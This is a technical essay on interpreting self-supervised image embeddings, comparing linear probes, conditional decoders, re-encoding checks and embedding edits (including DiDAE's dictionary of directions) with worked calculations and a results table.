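The backbone results support RCDM's main finding that self-supervised backbones are not invariant to the augmentations. The projector results are mixed. Its output had lost nearly everything these probes could use to detect rotation, but it still revealed whether a picture was grey. Since 80% of the pictures were in colour, the initial uncertainty was 0.72 bits. A probe that errs 2.6% of the time leaves at most 0.17 bits, so the information in the projector's output is at least

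H(0.2) − H(0.026) = 0.72 − 0.17 = 0.55 bits,

where H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability p. The projector therefore kept at least three quarters of the information about whether the picture was grey.

Bordes and colleagues concluded from their samples that projector embeddings seemed to have lost this information. They compared the projectors of DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, while the probes tested only SimCLR. The probes therefore don't contradict this conclusion for DINO. They make it doubtful for SimCLR, although the SimCLR projector that Bordes and colleagues used may differ from the one in the original paper.

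Both results could be correct for the same projector, because grey pictures were probably much rarer in the decoder's training data than in the probe's. Suppose the projector's output carries no more information about greyness than the probe's answer, and the probe misjudges 2.6% of colour pictures and 2.6% of grey ones. With 20% grey pictures, about 90% of those that the probe labels grey really are grey. If only 2% of the decoder's training photographs are grey, the figure falls to

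(0.02 × 0.974) / (0.02 × 0.974 + 0.98 × 0.026) ≈ 43%.

An exact decoder would then produce grey pictures in 43% of the samples from such an embedding. A set of three samples, the number Bordes and colleagues drew, would be all in colour 18% of the time. With 16 samples, that chance would fall to about 1 in 9,000, so a larger set would show whether the decoder fails to use the information. Training a probe on the same projector outputs would show whether they contain the information.

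### Checking with the encoder itself

Re-encoding the samples can help test whether the encoder discarded an attribute that varies among them. Suppose the original dog faces left, and an analyst re-encodes nine samples in which the dog faces left and seven in which it faces right. If the encoder discards direction, the two groups should be equally close to h on average. If the average distance is 0.20 for the left-facing dogs and 0.26 for the right-facing ones, the encoder may record direction.

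The difference might have another cause, such as the breed or the background. To control for these, the analyst can mirror each right-facing sample and measure its distance to h again. If most of these samples move closer to h, the encoder responds to the orientation of the picture, and the decoder failed to use that response. Mirroring also reverses the background, so this test works best with plain backgrounds.

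A simpler test is to compare the embeddings of a real picture and an altered copy. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* tested rotation this way with single characters on blank backgrounds. Every encoder's embeddings changed as the characters turned, though for less familiar scripts the similarity between the original and rotated embeddings did not always fall steadily with the angle. So if a decoder for one of these encoders drew letters at random angles, the analyst should suspect the decoder.

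### Inverting without a trained decoder

Methods that search for a matching picture don't depend on a decoder having learned to use the embedding. *Readout Representation* added noise to the features of 64 ImageNet photographs, then adjusted a reconstruction of each photograph until its features came close to the noisy ones. In the lower layers of VGG19, an older image classifier, the correlation between the noisy and original features could fall to 0.3 while the correlation between the reconstruction and the original photograph stayed above 0.9. The lower and middle layers of DINOv2 and the lower layers of CLIP showed a similar pattern.

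So a picture can be recovered despite an error in the features. But these layers are large and redundant. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, one of the tested VGG19 layers outputs about 803,000 numbers, while the picture has about 151,000. Small changes to the picture can move the features in at most 151,000 independent directions, so over 80% of the random noise lies in directions that no such change could produce, and it has little effect on the search. A summary vector of 2,048 numbers lacks this redundancy. The result therefore doesn't establish that summary vectors preserve fine detail, or that it is acceptable for a decoder to miss them by a similar amount.

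Kadkhodaie and colleagues developed a search that also yields varied samples. They trained a diffusion model to remove noise from ImageNet pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, without any condition. For a target picture, they recorded the average activity of each channel in the middle of this network. Sampling then alternated between two steps, starting from noise:

1. Adjust the noisy picture by gradient descent until its channel averages match the target's.
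2. Remove a little of the noise.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues generated eight pictures for each target. The pictures resembled the target but were not identical, and they varied more for some targets than for others. Kadkhodaie and colleagues interpreted the pictures by the same rule as Bordes and colleagues, but they used a method that matches the averages directly, so it doesn't depend on a conditional decoder having learned to use them.

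Applying this to DINO would require a change, because Kadkhodaie and colleagues studied the representation inside the denoiser, which works on noisy pictures. DINO was trained on clean pictures and may give meaningless embeddings for noisy ones, so an analyst could instead apply it to the denoiser's current estimate of the finished picture. Matching by gradient descent may also introduce faint patterns that affect only one encoder, and it doesn't guarantee that each possibility appears in the right proportion.

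Even without correct proportions, such a search can provide enough evidence to call an attribute discarded. The analyst starts from a sample in which the dog faces right and adjusts it to match the embedding of the left-facing original as closely as possible. If the result still shows a natural-looking dog facing right and the embeddings match almost exactly, the encoder gives practically the same embedding to both scenes. If the embeddings match only when the dog is turned around, the encoder probably records the direction. The analyst should also use an unrelated network to check the adjusted picture for hidden patterns, since an attack can change an embedding without visibly changing the picture.

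### What probes can miss

Newer encoders retain some information about viewing direction, which one might expect them to discard. Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, rendered scenes with a red and a blue sphere and kept the centres of both at the same pixels as the camera moved around them, so a probe could predict the viewing direction only from perspective, shading and shadows. Ding trained linear probes on eight frozen models and tested them on new scenes. For DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and MAE (an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures), the average error was between 2 and 3 degrees when the new camera positions were near those used in training, and between 6 and 8 degrees when they were well outside that range. Guessing would give an average error of 90 degrees.

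For comparison, Ding trained a small network only on measurements of the spheres' outlines and shadows. Its error was 2.4 degrees near the training cameras but 63 degrees well outside their range. High accuracy on familiar camera positions is therefore no evidence that an encoder represents viewpoint abstractly. It still shows that the encoder did not discard the viewpoint, because the viewpoint can be worked out from sizes and shadows.

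If a decoder given these features drew the spheres from random viewpoints, the decoder would be at fault. The finding may not extend to summary vectors, because Ding's probes used the tokens at the two objects, from layers before the final output. The results were also much weaker for scanned household objects. Probes trained within a single scene could still estimate the direction to within a few degrees near the training cameras, but failed well outside that range.

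A probe can also fail to predict an attribute that the embedding encodes. In the earlier example with u and v, a linear probe would fail because the dog's direction has no linear correlation with either one, but a multilayer probe could learn to predict it perfectly. With few labelled examples, even a multilayer probe may not learn the rule.

A probe tests only for attributes that someone has named and labelled. Bordes and colleagues give this as a reason to generate images. An analyst is unlikely to think of training a probe for a photographer's watermark, but would notice one that kept appearing in the samples. It makes sense to use samples to find candidate attributes and probes to test them.

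Information that a probe can read may also have little effect on what a system does. Ding tested this in PixArt-α, an image generator that also encodes the viewing direction. Removing the direction signal in one layer increased the error of a probe on the next layer from 7 to 37 degrees, so the signal influenced later processing. But when Ding changed the signal during generation to specify a view 90 or 180 degrees away, the view in the picture turned by at most 7 degrees.

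The same gap can arise when other software uses an embedding. Suppose an image search ranks photographs by the distance between their embeddings, and the direction the dog faces changes one number in the embedding from +0.01 to −0.01. If the embeddings of two photographs are otherwise 1 apart, having the dog face opposite ways in them increases the distance to √(1 + 0.02²) ≈ 1.0002. The direction would almost never affect the search results, even though a probe could recover it perfectly and a classifier trained on the same embeddings could learn to rely on it.

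## Testing a reading by editing the embedding

A probe can show that an embedding contains information about an attribute, but not whether the decoder uses that information or what else changes with it. An analyst can test both by changing part of the embedding, decoding the result and comparing the samples with those from the original. If the changed part carries the colour of a dog's collar, the collar should change colour, while the dog and the background should vary no more than they did in the original samples. A new collar colour is weak evidence by itself, because swapping in the embedding of an unrelated photograph would change the collar too.

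### Masking and copying dimensions

Bordes and colleagues edited embeddings from the backbone of a SimCLR ResNet-50 without using any labels:

1. They found the photograph's nearest neighbours in embedding space, which often share several of its attributes.
2. For each of the 2,048 numbers, they counted how many neighbours had a value other than zero. A ResNet-50 replaces negative activations with zero before it averages the grid, so a zero means that a feature is inactive everywhere in the picture.
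3. They selected the numbers that were most often non-zero.
4. They set these to zero in the photograph's embedding, or replaced them with the values from another photograph.
5. They decoded the edited embedding several times.

The main example is a photograph of a dog wearing clothes. Only one dog among the neighbours wore any, so the selected numbers mostly described the dogs and surroundings that the neighbours had in common. Setting these numbers to zero produced samples with various clothes and no dog. Replacing them with the values from a photograph of an unclothed dog produced samples of that dog in clothes. The clothes varied, so the unedited numbers seem to determine the presence of clothing more firmly than the particular garment.

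In another example, the same procedure removed the background and kept the dog. When Bordes and colleagues instead copied in the values from a second photograph, the dog got a new background but also a new pose. As a control, they masked the numbers that were most often zero. The background stayed fixed, and the dog's breed changed slightly from sample to sample. The control makes the result much more convincing, since masking any set of numbers might have disturbed the background.

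They conclude that self-supervised encoders store object and background in different dimensions. The clothed dog fits this less well, because in that example the most common dimensions carried both the dog and the background. The procedure finds whatever a photograph's neighbours share, which differs between photographs. To show that certain dimensions always carry the background, one would have to select them with some photographs and mask them in others.

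Bordes and colleagues also subtracted one photograph's embedding from another's and added the difference to a third, which sometimes replaced the background. The difference between two photographs includes everything that distinguishes them, so this works best with a pair that differs in only one respect.

### Embeddings that match no real image

After masking, the samples of the dog had a wide variety of unnatural backgrounds. These suggest that the decoder was extrapolating, though Bordes and colleagues take them as a sign that all the background information was gone. If it were, an ideal decoder would generate ordinary backgrounds, such as lawns and living rooms, about as often as they occur in photographs of dogs. Setting a feature to zero marks it as absent rather than unknown, and perhaps no photograph lacks all of those features at once.

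If no image has the edited embedding h′, the level set of h′ is empty and p(x|h′) is undefined. The decoder still produces a picture, but neither the encoder nor the data determines what that picture should be.

In the simplest case, an encoder records the collar colour twice, in two numbers a and b that are both +1 for red and −1 for blue. A decoder might compute the colour as

q·a + (1 − q)·b.

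In every real photograph a equals b, so all values of q give the same correct colour and training does not favour any of them. Changing a alone from +1 to −1 gives 1 − 2q. The collar turns blue if q = 1, stays red if q = 0 and gets an undefined colour if q = 0.5. These three decoders are equally good on real photographs, but an analyst would draw a different conclusion about a from each.

Replacing embedding values with ones copied from many other photographs is safer than setting them to zero, because each value then occurs in some real image, although there may still be no image that produces the combination. An analyst can measure the distance from the edited embedding to the nearest real one and compare it with the usual distance between neighbouring photographs.

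The quality of a decoded picture is a poor guide to whether the edited embedding still matches a photograph. Karthikeyan and colleagues added Gaussian noise to DINO embeddings of churches and found that the content of the decoded pictures changed while their quality held up. A decoder trained on churches can fill in a plausible church from its prior even when the embedding matches no photograph.

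Re-encoding the decoded picture is more informative. Neukirch and colleagues mixed the ConvNeXt feature grids of two photographs in different proportions, decoded each mixture, and compared the re-encoded picture with the mixed grid. The match was best for the unmixed grids and usually worst for an equal mixture. They take this to indicate that the average of two feature grids is generally not well defined. Some mixtures still produced sensible-looking pictures, with a bird from one photograph in the landscape of the other.

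### Weakening a concept instead of removing it

For concept steering, Neukirch and colleagues made a gentler edit. They used an existing method to split ConvNeXt's features into several parts, each confined to its own linear subspace and called a concept. They then reduced one part φ_c to a quarter of its size and left the rest alone:

φ′ = φ − 0.75·φ_c.

They decoded the original and the edited features from the same starting noise and calculated the colour difference at every pixel. They repeated this for five starting noises and took the median of the five differences to map where the picture had changed.

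Neukirch and colleagues show the maps for four photographs of indigo buntings, a species of blue bird. One concept affected mainly the sky and background, another the bird's head and breast, and a third the branches and leaves. The maps show where a concept affects the image but not how, so the analyst still has to look at the pictures. The maps were also rescaled before being displayed, which can make weak and strong effects look alike. Weakening a random subspace of the same size would show how much change to expect from any edit.

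Weakening a concept worked better than strengthening it. They suspect that strengthening produces feature vectors longer than any the decoder was trained on, which would be another case of embeddings that match no real image.

### DiDAE's dictionary of directions

Single dimensions and neighbourhoods are a crude way to divide up an embedding. DiDAE, by Bender and colleagues, uses a dictionary of directions v_k, each of length 1, and describes an embedding by how far it extends along each:

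h ≈ h̄ + Σ c_k·v_k,

where h̄ is the average embedding and c_k is the coefficient of direction k. The dictionary can come from three sources.

Orthogonal Procrustes finds perpendicular directions for labelled attributes, such as blond hair, so that the embeddings' coefficients along those directions match the labels as closely as possible. It minimises ‖ZΩ − S‖², where Z contains the centred embeddings, S contains the labels, and the columns of Ω are the directions. The solution is Ω = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of ZᵀS.

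Without labels, the singular vectors of Z give the directions in which the embeddings vary most. These directions need not match anything a person would name. On synthetic pictures of a square, they separated the square's colour from the background's but mixed the square's horizontal and vertical positions.

A sparse autoencoder learns more directions than the embedding has dimensions and represents each picture with only a few of them. Bender and colleagues tested one on pictures that each contained several of a thousand possible three-digit numbers. Switching off one direction removed one number and left the neighbouring numbers intact. They kept only the examples in which re-encoding confirmed that the chosen direction, and no other, had switched off, so the test shows that clean edits are possible but doesn't measure how common they are.

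An edit changes one coefficient:

h′ = h + (c_k′ − c_k)·v_k.

*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) describes an earlier version of the method, which either reversed the sign of c_k or moved the embedding along v_k until a linear classifier's score changed sign but kept its size. The second edit needs a step of −2(w·h)/(w·v_k), where w contains the classifier's weights. If w·h is 1 and w·v_k is only 0.01, the step has a length of 200, which takes the embedding far beyond any real one. The later version sets c_k′ to the lowest or highest value observed among validation photographs. This keeps the coefficient within a realistic range but, as Bender and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't constrain the edited embedding as a whole. Because the value comes from the most extreme photograph in the set, each edit also makes the attribute unusually strong or weak.

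DiDAE decodes h′ from noise that would reproduce the original photograph, much as unCLIP does for its variations, so an attribute may stay unchanged only because the noise preserves it. Bender and colleagues note that, for their ImageNet decoder, the noise alone can nearly determine the image, so the edit has little effect. To learn what a direction encodes, an analyst should also decode h and h′ from several fresh starting noises, using the same ones for both.

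### Directions that carry several attributes

Karthikeyan and colleagues averaged the DINO embeddings of all faces with an attribute and added the result to another face's embedding. This could give a face blond hair, but adding the average for bald faces could also make a woman look like a man, because most bald people in the dataset are men.

A small calculation shows how this happens. Let u be the direction that records baldness and m the direction that records being male. If all bald people in a collection are men and 40% of the others are, the difference between the average embeddings of the two groups is

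u + (1 − 0.4)·m = u + 0.6·m.

Adding this difference to a woman's embedding moves it more than halfway towards a man's. Comparing bald men only with other men would leave only u.

Directions found without labels can also change several attributes at once. Karthikeyan and colleagues used principal component analysis on faces and found directions that affected forehead size, hair length and background colour. They report that these were less cleanly separated than similar directions in GANs.

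Bender and colleagues measured separation by making two edits to the same picture, along different directions. Another network, trained to recognise two relevant attributes, scored how each edit changed them. Their diversity score is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two changes, so it is 0% if both edits do the same thing and 100% if the changes are perpendicular.

They also used the edited pictures to correct classifiers that relied on a misleading attribute. If an edit changed only that attribute, they added the edited picture to the training data with its original label. The "gain" in the table is the share of the classifier's remaining error that adding these pictures removed, averaged over groups of pictures with and without the attribute. SCE is an earlier method that searches for each edit with gradients.

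| Pictures | Dictionary | Edits per second | Diversity | Gain with DiDAE | Gain with SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic squares | Procrustes | 47.8 | 66.1% | 77.0% | 90.6% |
| Faces | Procrustes | 14.3 | 71.8% | 35.5% | 23.4% |
| Tissue | Sparse autoencoder | 0.35 | 7.9% | 35.0% | 22.2% |

SCE made only about 0.02 edits per second. Bender and colleagues give most weight to the gain because it is measured on real test pictures, and an edit that merely fools a classifier wouldn't be useful for training it.

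The diversity scores support the claim that the directions are separate on squares and faces. The paper points out that the face scores favour DiDAE, because the scoring network learned from the same labels as the dictionary. On tissue, where the dictionary had no labels, the two edits changed the measured attributes in almost the same way, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.92. A large gain is therefore possible even when the directions are poorly separated.

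The reverse problem is that several directions can carry one attribute. Bender and colleagues removed the direction for the misleading attribute from the embeddings and retrained a linear classifier on what remained. The gain was 22.6% for faces, compared with 70.6% when they trained the same kind of classifier on edited pictures. They explain the smaller gain by saying that other directions still carried the attribute. If a decoder still draws a red collar after an analyst removes the "collar" direction, the removed direction may still have carried the colour, as in the example with a and b.

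### Freight cars and fireboats

Bender and colleagues also used DiDAE to find out what a classifier relies on. The classifier distinguished freight cars from passenger cars using DINOv3 features. The dictionary was a public sparse autoencoder with 6,144 directions for CLIP embeddings. They approximated the classifier's score with a small number of these directions, edited the embeddings of photographs along each one and decoded the results. They counted an edit as a verified flip if the real classifier changed its decision about the decoded picture and the intended coefficient had moved the right way when the picture was re-encoded.

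The direction with the most verified flips changed the body of the car, which is a legitimate reason to change the decision. Railway tracks came next, with 40 verified flips, followed by graffiti, which earlier researchers had identified as a misleading cue for freight cars. After one round of correction for tracks, the average accuracy over the four groups rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. The original classifier had misclassified only one of 28 freight cars with tracks and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks. The improvement is small and may come from a single photograph, since one freight car with tracks counts for 0.9 percentage points in the average.

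The edited pictures showed that the direction automatically named "tracks" represents a central view along a receding track, not rails in general. But the edits often rearranged the whole scene, and many left no car. The classifier labelled these pictures of empty tracks as freight cars. It received the finished picture, not the edited embedding, so its decision could have changed because of the view, the missing car or anything else the decoder altered. Bender and colleagues suspect that photographs of trains fall into many separate clusters, forcing the decoder to jump between them, but they have not tested this.

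A second example shows why decoding matters. A classifier was trained to distinguish fireboats from lifeboats on photographs selected so that a water jet identified the class. The linear approximation predicted that edits along the water-jet direction would change 444 decisions. The real classifier changed its decision on 109 of the decoded pictures, and 92 of those passed the re-encoding check. Without decoding, a direction automatically named "hertfordshire" would have ranked second, with 309 predicted changes, but only four passed the check.

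### What re-encoding can separate

The check for verified flips is lenient because the coefficient only has to move in the right direction, by any amount. If the edits had no effect on the coefficient, about half would pass by chance. For the water jet, 84% of the changed decisions passed, which is clearly better than chance but doesn't show how closely the pictures matched the edited embeddings.

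A stricter check uses the size of the movement. Let x₀ and x₁ be pictures decoded from h and h′ with the same noise. Their embeddings differ by

f(x₁) − f(x₀) = α·(h′ − h) + r,

where r is perpendicular to the edit. A faithful edit has α close to 1 and a small r. If α is 0.1 and r is nine times as long as the movement along the edit, the coefficient has moved the right way, but most of the change is something the analyst didn't ask for.

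Re-encoding can also help find the cause of an unwanted change. If adding baldness turns a woman into a man, the analyst can check the coefficient for gender in h′. If it has already changed there, the direction encodes gender as well as baldness. If it changes only in the re-encoded picture, the decoder probably added the change because its training data contained few bald women.

This check misses some changes. If the encoder ignores sky colour but the decoder draws darker skies over railway tracks, the re-encoded picture can match h′ perfectly while a viewer wrongly concludes that the direction carries sky colour. Recolouring only the sky in a photograph would reveal the mistake, because the embedding would stay the same.

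Even a faithful edit shows only that the decoder responds to a direction. For a linear classifier on the same embedding, the edit changes the score by (c_k′ − c_k)·(w·v_k), which is zero if the classifier gives that direction no weight, however much the picture changes. The analyst can calculate this change without decoding and use the decoded pictures to find out what the direction means. For image search or any other use of the embedding, the equivalent test is to replace h with h′ and see whether the results change.
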